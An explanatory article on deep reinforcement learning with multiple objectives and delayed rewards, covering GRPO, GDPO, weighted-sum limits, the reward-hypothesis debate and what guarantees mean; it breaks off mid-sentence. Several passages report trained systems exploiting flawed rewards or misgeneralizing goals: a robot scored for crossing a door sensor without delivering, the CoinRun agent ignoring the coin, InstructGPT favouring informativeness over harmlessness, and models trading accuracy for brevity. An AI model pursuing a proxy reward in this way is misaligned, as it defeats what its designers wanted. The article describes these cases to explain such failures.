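# Multiple objectives and delayed rewards in deep reinforcement learning, and what can honestly be promised about the results

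## What a reinforcement learner is trained to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores for its actions, without being told which action is right. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with better scores become more likely. The program's actions also affect which situations it meets next, and therefore which data it learns from (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers to choose the actions. Engineers have used it to drive cars, manage energy and steer stratospheric balloons, and AI companies use it to improve language models that have already learned from large amounts of text.

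Most real tasks have several conflicting goals, and the result that matters often comes long after the decisions that caused it. Both facts make it hard to predict what a trained system will do, and even harder to promise anything about it.

### The training loop

Picture a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its designers award 10 points when it arrives, deduct 0.1 points per step for energy, and deduct 10 points if it hits something. (Choosing such numbers when the goals conflict is a problem of its own.)

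At each step, the robot's sensors describe its situation by giving its position, battery level and distances to nearby objects. This description is the state. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often by giving each possible action a probability and drawing one at random. The robot then rolls forward, its battery drains a little, and perhaps someone steps out of an office, which puts the robot in a new state. The designers' formula produces a number for what just happened, called the reward. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm changes the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The process then repeats, usually in a simulator, because it would be impractical to let a robot crash thousands of times in a real building.

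The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this property as making the state "a sufficient summary of the past".

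Real robots often violate the assumption that the state is fully visible. For example, a person who has just walked behind a pillar is still in the building but no longer appears in the camera image. Designers can give the policy its last few images or a memory, and this often works well enough. But Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best policy under such partial information is computationally intractable in general, so practical systems approximate it. Theorems that assume a fully visible state may therefore not apply to these robots.

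### Return, value and advantage

Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in a run, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the run ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 15 steps away is multiplied by 0.86 and one 17 steps away by 0.84, so discounting alone favours the faster route.

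The discount factor also sets how far ahead consequences matter. Murphy suggests reading $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the policy in effect plans for about two seconds. A 10-point collision penalty ten seconds ahead would then count for about 0.06 points, so choosing $\gamma$ is a safety decision.

Since chance plays a part, training tries to raise the expected return, meaning the average over many runs. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the robot follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that. The advantage is the action value minus the state's value, so it is positive when $a$ does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

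$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains value, action value and advantage using chess. The value is how good a position is under a fixed way of playing, the action value is how good a particular next move is from that position, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction. The route through the lobby takes 15 steps and, without a collision, returns 7.20 after the discount and the energy penalty. But the lobby is crowded, and one run in five ends in a collision that takes off 10 points (ignoring the discount on that penalty), so the action value is 5.20. The back corridor takes 17 steps, has no people in it, and has an action value of 6.86. If the current policy picks each route half the time, the value of being at the junction is 6.03. The corridor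 then has an advantage of +0.83 and the lobby −0.83, so the update makes the robot more likely to choose the corridor, even though the lobby gives a higher return on four runs out of five. If a collision took off 1 point instead of 10, the lobby's action value would be 7.00, and the update would favour the lobby.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate them while the policy learns. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most common of these methods, also removes the incentive to change the policy very far in any single update.

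### What the neural network adds and takes away

For a small problem, a table can replace the network. If the robot moved on a ten-by-ten grid with five possible actions, 500 entries would hold the value of every action in every cell, and an engineer could read them line by line.

If the robot has a camera, training will visit almost none of the possible states. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than $10^{240}$ possible versions. A network replaces the table with a function that takes numbers describing the state and returns probabilities for the actions. The function depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Because the same weights are used for every state, what the robot learns in one hallway also changes its behaviour in similar hallways it has never seen. Learning from camera images would not work without this generalisation.

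The same mechanism also means that an update that improves behaviour at one corner can worsen it at another. Engineers also have no table entry to look up for what the system will do when a child runs out of a doorway. They can feed in one state at a time and observe the action, but they cannot check every state. This makes safety work harder, because engineers who certify conventional critical systems rely heavily on understanding the design, and a file of trained weights gives them little to understand. Mathematical checks over whole sets of inputs can replace part of the inspection that a table allowed.

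### Machines and language models

Deep reinforcement learning now has two main uses that bear on promises about behaviour, and they look less alike than they are.

The first is control of machines. States are sensor readings, actions are motor commands, and a step may last a fraction of a second. Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the policy the "controller", and they use costs instead of rewards.

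The second is the training of language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the new state. In the usual set-up, the reward is zero for every token until the last, when the whole answer gets a score, so a 2,000-token answer involves 2,000 decisions but only one score.

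The reward can come from people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that answer $w$ beats answer $l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then trains against the reward model's predictions of what raters would choose. For mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward more directly by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against a set of tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards, although they confirm only that the answer matches or the code passes those tests.

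A language-model agent searches, runs a program, reads the output and acts again, over many turns. Murphy points out that the effects of such actions may be unknown in advance, random and irreversible, and that the reward may come late. In those respects, an agent with access to a company's files is more like the delivery robot than like a chatbot that answers a single question.

### How GRPO updates a language model

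Training a critic for a language model takes a lot of memory and compute, because the critic is typically another network of about the same size as the policy. It is also hard to make the critic accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving reasoning with verifiable rewards.

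The idea is to let several answers to the same prompt serve as each other's yardstick. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers from the current policy, scores each one, and computes for answer $i$ with reward $r_i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The group average replaces the value function, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale. The update raises the probability of every token in an above-average answer and lowers it for every token in a below-average one. A clipping rule like PPO's limits large changes. All tokens in an answer receive the same advantage, including those that had no effect on the result.

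For example, eight answers to a mathematics problem might be scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no signal. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for prompts that are too easy or too hard. Critics also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it is small on very easy or very hard prompts, which can inflate the update. One variant omits the division.

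The original experiment used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 answers to each, and scored them with a learned reward model. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* also included a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, which helps prevent the policy from overfitting to the reward. Many later implementations drop that penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, so an outsider cannot tell from the name GRPO alone whether the penalty was used.

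### Three questions about a trained policy

The statement "the policy achieved a high reward" answers at most one of three questions about a system, but people routinely take it as an answer to all three.

Training probably does not fully maximise the reward. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises expected return, provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. No small change would improve on a local optimum, but a very different policy might still do much better. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes standard deep methods as often brittle to the choice of settings and inefficient in their use of data. Developers can at least investigate how well training maximised the reward by repeating the training and comparing the rewards achieved.

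The reward may not measure what the designers wanted. Suppose a sensor at the door registers an arrival whenever the robot crosses it. A robot that leaves the parcel in the corridor and reaches the door still receives its full 10 points. Better training would only make it do this more reliably, and the training curve cannot show the problem because every point on it comes from the same sensor.

A policy may behave differently in use than it did in training, even when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it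 to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same score in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives the example of InstructGPT. OpenAI intended the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the goal it learned looked more like being informative even when that is harmful.

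Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn a related distinction, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. The faulty door sensor is a gap between wishes and blueprint. The gap between blueprint and behaviour covers both poor training and changed conditions, which seem better kept apart because their remedies differ. More training helps a policy that has not yet learned to reach the coin, but it doesn't help one that has learned to run to the right unless the levels also change.

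### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a statement that, under stated assumptions, a property holds either always or with a stated probability. For the delivery robot, it might read: "The robot never touches a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second, provided that its sensors detect everyone within 3 metres and its brakes meet their specification." The property is that the robot doesn't touch anyone while moving above that speed, and the assumptions follow "provided that". The word "never" gives the guarantee's strength, which is that the property always holds.

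*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of computer-controlled machines, separates abstract guarantees, which hold in a mathematical model, from operational guarantees, which hold for the real system. An abstract guarantee carries over to the real system when the model's assumptions hold there. If a robot's sensor fails to detect a glass wall, the proof about the model is still correct, but it no longer applies to the robot.

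Strength needs equal care when it is a matter of probability. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) gives a guarantee of this form:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\mathbb{P}\{\text{the system meets its safety specification}\} \ge 0.93\} \ge 0.96$$

The inner number is the chance that the system stays safe. The outer number is the confidence in that claim, which rests on a limited sample of data that might be unrepresentative by chance. If the specification covered one delivery and the robot made 50 a day, the inner number would still allow an average of 3.5 unsafe deliveries a day, so quoting only the 96% confidence would badly mislead a buyer.

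*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around three parts: a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof others can audit. The specification states the property to be proved, and most of the proof's assumptions are in the world model. How useful the proof is depends largely on which property was chosen. A theorem that training converges is a valid guarantee about the score, but it doesn't establish whether the robot will hit anyone.

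## Adding several objectives into one reward

The delivery robot's reward already combines three objectives: arriving, saving energy and avoiding collisions. The designers scored each objective separately, multiplied each score by a fixed weight and added the results. Researchers call this a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation. For $k$ objectives it is:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_k r_k$$

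Expected returns add up in the same way. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$ alone, and all the objectives share one discount factor, then:

$$J(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + w_2 J_2(\pi) + \cdots + w_k J_k(\pi)$$

This is the method's main attraction, because any algorithm that maximises one reward will work on the sum without changes.

The weights determine how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another. With penalties of 10 points per collision and 0.1 per step for energy, and ignoring the discount, one collision lowers the score as much as 100 steps of energy use, so a policy that causes one extra collision and saves 101 steps gets a higher score. Few designers would accept that trade if asked directly. The weights also depend on units. A team that switches from metres to centimetres to measure the robot's distance from people must divide the weight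 on distance by 100 to keep the same behaviour.

### A route that no weights select

Suppose the robot can take three routes, and each gets a score from 0 to 10 for speed and another for clearance, meaning how much room it leaves around people. Route A scores (10, 0), route B scores (4, 4) and route C scores (0, 10). Let $w$ be the weight on speed and $1-w$ the weight on clearance. The totals are then:

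$$A: 10w \qquad B: 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 \qquad C: 10(1-w)$$

The totals for A and C always add up to 10, so the higher one is at least 5. Route B always gets 4, so no choice of weights selects it.

Yet the operator may want route B. Neither of the other routes is better on one score without being worse on the other, so B is Pareto-optimal among the three. Only B gives an operator at least 3 points on both scores. But tuning the weights will not make the robot choose it. As an engineer raises the weight on speed, the robot keeps taking route C until $w$ reaches 0.5, then switches directly to route A.

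On a graph of speed against clearance, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. If B scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest weighted sum for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the robot chose between A and C by coin toss, it would average 5 on both scores and beat B, which is a possible defence of the weighted sum. But every delivery would still score zero on one of the two scores, and the operator may care about individual deliveries.

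### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that for a large class of problems, no Markov reward can produce a ranking of policies that a weighted sum cannot. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. The theorem covers rules that rank all possible policies by their expected returns $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ on the separate objectives. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too.

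The proof uses the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. If $m(\pi)$ is the list of these numbers and $R$ lists the reward for each state and action, the expected return is $J(\pi) = R \cdot m(\pi)$, which is linear in $m(\pi)$. If $R$ reproduces a ranking that depends only on $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, two policies that match on all of those must tie, so they must have the same $J$. A linear function that stays the same whenever $k$ other linear functions stay the same must be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that affects no ranking. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

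The theorem excludes several rules that people often want:

- Strict priorities, which rank policies by the first objective and use the second only to break ties.
- The best worst case, which ranks each policy by the lowest of its returns.
- Thresholds, which count how many objectives reach a required level, or maximise one objective once another has reached its level.

There are exceptions, but in all of them the rule for combining objectives has little effect. For instance, a Markov reward can express the goal of maximizing the lowest return if the same objective always has the lowest return, because the others then never matter.

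A weighted sum can fail to represent a threshold. Suppose the operator wants an expected clearance of at least 4 and, among policies that achieve this, the highest speed. If each policy is written as (speed, clearance), this operator prefers (1, 4) to (9, 3), and a weighted sum agrees only if the weight on clearance is more than 8 times the weight on speed. The operator also prefers (2, 4) to (1, 12), which requires the weight on speed to be more than 8 times the weight on clearance. No pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions. Training methods that treat limits and priorities separately from the reward avoid this problem.

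The theorem does not rule out a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that such a reward exists for any policy that is deterministic (it never picks at random) and stationary (it always does the same thing in the same state). The reward is 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other action. So there is a reward that sends the robot down route B.

That reward is not much use, because the designers would have to know the right action in every state to write it down, and if they knew that, they would hardly need reinforcement learning. It also ranks imperfect policies badly. A robot that strays from route B for two steps loses the same amount of reward whether it strays into an empty hall or into a crowd. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly, which is why Skalse and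 Abate chose to study whole rankings.

The theorem does not show how much a designer loses by approximating an excluded rule with a weighted sum. The loss could be small in many applications.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These limits bear on the claim in "Reward is enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could give rise to all the abilities that people associate with intelligence. In the paper's example, an agent earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to learn to navigate, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

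They held that a reward consisting of a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover.

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn to imitate, but they object that a weighted combination restricts which solutions an agent can find, as with route B. They also reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles many rewards also handles one, while the reverse does not hold. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again.

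The first objection is the strongest, since Skalse and Abate later proved a general version of it. They also proved a result that counts against the claim about risk. Someone averse to risk may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return of every conceivable run. This may be possible in a particular environment where only some runs can occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

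The argument from biology seems weaker. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. This is good evidence that several signals work well in practice, but it does not show that they are necessary. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one external reward might develop its own internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives by selecting for reproduction alone, but they reply that designing for several objectives from the start is more practical.

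They also give a safety reason to prefer several objectives, even if one would be enough. An agent that pursues pebbles without limit resembles the machine in the well-known thought experiment that turns everything into paperclips. A system with explicit objectives could at least report which trade-off it made, so that people could review and correct it.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take up an older claim of Sutton's, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Instead of arguing for or against it, they work out exactly when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The hypothesis holds for a Markov reward if and only if the preferences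 satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then mixing both with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change the order.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in preference, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
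- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step $t$ to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they give every complete history a value $u$. That already allows a reward of a sort, namely the change in $u$ at each step, but it could depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. It gives the value of a history $h$ with step $t$ added at the front the familiar form of a reward plus a discounted remainder:

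$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

A limit on an average breaks two of the axioms. Suppose the operator again wants an average clearance of at least 4 and then the highest speed. Prospect X has speed 2 and clearance 4, written (2, 4), and Y has (10, 2), so X is better because Y breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with Z, which has (0, 10), the mixture with X averages (1, 7) and the mixture with Y averages (5, 6). Both mixtures meet the limit and the one with Y is faster, so the preference reverses and independence fails. Continuity fails too. A prospect W with (3, 4) is better than X, and X is better than Y, so continuity requires some mixture of W and Y to be exactly as good as X. But adding any amount of Y to W pushes the average clearance below the limit, which makes the mixture worse than X. Bowling and colleagues construct examples of the same kind.

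The theorem does not seem enough to show that people who set such limits are irrational. The preference reverses because Z has clearance to spare, which makes up for what Y lacks, and an operator with an agreed limit on the average has good reason to use the excess. The theorem is better read as a test for designers. If the goal includes a limit like this, adding rewards together will not express it.

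### How GRPO blurs the total

Developers of language models commonly want answers that are correct, follow a required format and stay short. They usually add up the rewards for these goals and train on the total with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this method discards information, apart from any problem with how the rewards are weighted.

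Their smallest example has two answers to one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071 (in the version that divides by one less than the number of answers), so GRPO's advantages are:

$$\frac{0 - 0.5}{0.7071} = -0.7071 \qquad \frac{1 - 0.5}{0.7071} = +0.7071$$

If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages. The update therefore favours the better answer equally strongly whether it beat the other on both requirements or on only one.

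Their fix, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each reward separately and adds the results afterwards. For answer $j$:

$$A_j = \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Before that step, and with equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071. So do totals of 1 and 2, which seems reasonable because the better answer scores higher on exactly one reward in both cases. Totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.4142, because the better answer scores higher on both rewards.

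GDPO separates fewer cases than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe three answers with a total reward of 1 each, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, and expect GDPO to give these answers non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages are all zero because the normalised scores for the two rewards are equal and opposite. GDPO does separate equal totals in other groups. For example, if two of four answers earn only the first reward, one earns only the second and one earns neither, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.37 to each answer that earns the first reward and 0.63 to the one that earns the second, which is rarer.

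GDPO still forms a weighted sum within each group, but it divides each weight by the spread of that reward among the answers, so the effective weights change from prompt to prompt. If three sampled runs took routes A, B and C, GDPO would still give B the lowest advantage, at −0.26, while A and C would get +0.13 each.

### Tests on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights learned to call software tools from 4,000 examples. One reward was for correct format, and the other was based on comparing the calls with correct ones. Results are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test. The smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model's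 accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher with GDPO.

On the smaller model, they also tried a simpler remedy, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

The mathematics task rewarded answers for being correct and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and tested them on five sets of problems. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's statement that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is a little too strong. The largest gap in accuracy was on the AIME, a hard American school competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. With GRPO, that model's correctness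 reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps.

All three models were less accurate on the AIME after this training than before it, with both methods. The 4-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO. The models had learned to give shorter responses, which made them less accurate on hard problems.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on 24,000 programming problems. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, GDPO achieved a higher test pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO did better on the other two objectives. On CodeContests, for example, 2.5% of programs failed to compile or crashed with GDPO, compared with 3.9% with GRPO,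 and 15.8% of answers were too long, compared with 19.3%.

Other groups have found larger effects. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models at Apple to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. When they added the three rewards together and used ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-weight model scored worse after training than before on all three benchmarks. Its score for correct and complete descriptions fell from 43.3 to 38.0. Normalising the rewards separately instead raised that score to 52.0.

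### Why an easy reward can win at any weight

In the mathematics experiment, both methods drove the length reward almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A model can shorten nearly any answer, including those it can't make correct. Liu and colleagues tried giving the length reward a smaller weight with the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

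GRPO's formula accounts for part of this. On a hard problem, every answer in the group may be wrong. The correctness reward is then the same for all of them, and only length varies. The total is the weight times the length reward, so both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation contain the weight, and it cancels:

$$\frac{w\,r_j - w\,\text{mean}(r)}{w\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

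If every answer in a group is wrong and the weighted rewards are added before normalising, a short answer gets the same advantage whether the weight on length is 1 or 0.01. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so a small weight does reduce the incentive to be brief relative to the incentives from other prompts. But within that group, brevity is still the only thing rewarded.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *LightningRL*, where a model writes several tokens at once and earns rewards for accuracy and speed. They normalised the two rewards separately and found fewer ties between answers and steadier training. They also discarded any prompt for which no sampled answer was correct, because speed alone would otherwise have decided the update.

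Liu and colleagues address this by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct, so a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model towards shorter answers. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-weight model on the AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
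| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model became more accurate than the original and still gave far fewer long answers. Lowering the weight on length now had a steady effect.

Suppose, for example, that short answers to a hard problem are correct 10% of the time and long ones 30%, and that both rewards have a weight of 1. Under the ordinary length reward, short answers earn an average of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and long ones earn 0.3. Under the conditional reward, short answers earn only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 for long ones. On an easier problem, where short answers are correct 60% of the time and long ones 80%, short answers still earn more under the conditional reward, 1.2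 against 0.8. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it suggests that the condition forces a model to maximise the harder reward first. The model can still give up some accuracy to be brief, but it gains much less by doing so where correct answers are rare. The experiments fit this pattern, since only 1.4% of the same model's answers to the easier MATH problems were too long.

A conditional reward can also lead to options that a weighted sum of the original scores would miss. If the delivery robot earned speed points only on routes with a clearance of at least 3, route A would score 0, B would still score 4 and C would score $10(1-w)$. Route B would win whenever $w$, the weight on speed, was above 0.6.

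The condition has to be chosen carefully. Ye and colleagues rewarded good writing only if a description's length was within a set range of a reference description's length. With only an upper limit, the model's descriptions shrank to about 60% of their original length, probably because a model that writes less makes fewer mistakes. A lower limit of half the reference length prevented this.

### Weights that change during training

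Another weakness of fixed weights is that they stay the same even though a model learns some objectives sooner than others. Once nearly all answers do equally well on one reward, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, point out that GDPO can amplify this noise. Differences of 0.05 on a reward that the model has nearly mastered can become normalised scores of 1.41, about as large as those for a reward it is still learning.

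Their method, stage-aware weighting, recalculates the weights for every batch. It measures how much each reward varies relative to its average, using the coefficient of variation, and gives each reward a weight in proportion:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{std}(r_k)}{\text{mean}(r_k)} \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\text{CV}_1 + \cdots + \text{CV}_n}$$

For example, if 90% of answers earn one reward and 4% earn another, the coefficients are 0.33 and 4.9, and the second reward gets 94% of the weight. With GDPO, the method multiplies all the weights by the number of rewards to preserve the overall scale. Developers can also multiply the weights by their own priorities.

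The method added less than 3% to the time per training step, while an alternative that compares the objectives' gradients added about 160% to 190%. Its gains in performance were small but mostly consistent. On tool calling, it raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, which another language model scored out of 20, it raised the score from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO.

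The weighting rule warrants caution for two reasons. Adding a constant to a reward changes no preference between answers, but it does change the coefficient of variation. If a reward's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, the coefficient is 1, and adding 3 points to every score reduces it to 0.14. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters because they have to shift any reward that can be negative. A reward can also vary little when the model hasn't mastered the task. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and the method moved weight towards format, but the finished models got about a third of the leaderboard's tasks right.

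One result from the same experiments disagrees with the GDPO paper. He and colleagues found that on tool calling with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, plain GDPO scored 35.6% and plain GRPO 36.3%. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO ahead, by 40.9% to 39.2%, with the same model and training examples. The two groups used different versions of the leaderboard, which may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also averaged over five training runs, while He and colleagues averaged over four evaluations, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training. One lucky or unlucky training run could easily produce GRPO's 0.7-point lead, or the 0.2 points that stage-aware weighting added to GDPO on the smaller model.

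## Learning several trade-offs and choosing among them afterwards

An engineer who sets the weights before training commits to a trade-off without seeing the alternatives. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), the engineer usually trains a policy, dislikes the behaviour, changes the weights and trains again until the result is acceptable, without learning how much better the untried weights might have been. The guide gives the example of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. A first study got acceptable results by training a controller on a single reward, but a later one found better controllers by trying several ways of combining the two goals.

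Other methods learn a set of policies, or one policy that can behave in many ways, and let someone choose a trade-off after seeing the results.

### The Pareto front and the part that weights can reach

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. If $J_i(\pi)$ is again the expected return on objective $i$, policy $\pi$ is on the front when there is no $\pi'$ with

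$$J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad J_i(\pi') > J_i(\pi) \text{ for at least one } i$$

Weighted sums reach only part of the Pareto front. A convex coverage set contains just enough policies to include a best one for every possible set of weights. The delivery robot's three routes, A, B and C, are all on the Pareto front, but only A and C are in the convex coverage set.

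If the robot may choose its route at random, a coin toss between A and C dominates B, so B is no longer on the front. In general, random mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can match or beat every other policy's average results. But random choice is not always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random, and that nobody should adopt a dam policy with some probability of flooding the town below.

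### One network for every set of weights

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which trains a single network for all weights on the objectives. An ordinary Q-network takes a state and outputs the estimated return for each action. This one takes the state and the weights, and outputs a separate estimate for each action and objective, so with five actions and two objectives it outputs ten numbers.

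For each training run, the algorithm draws weights $\omega$ at random and mostly takes the action with the highest weighted sum. It stores every step with its separate rewards, so it can reuse the step to train the network for other weights. The target for an update is:

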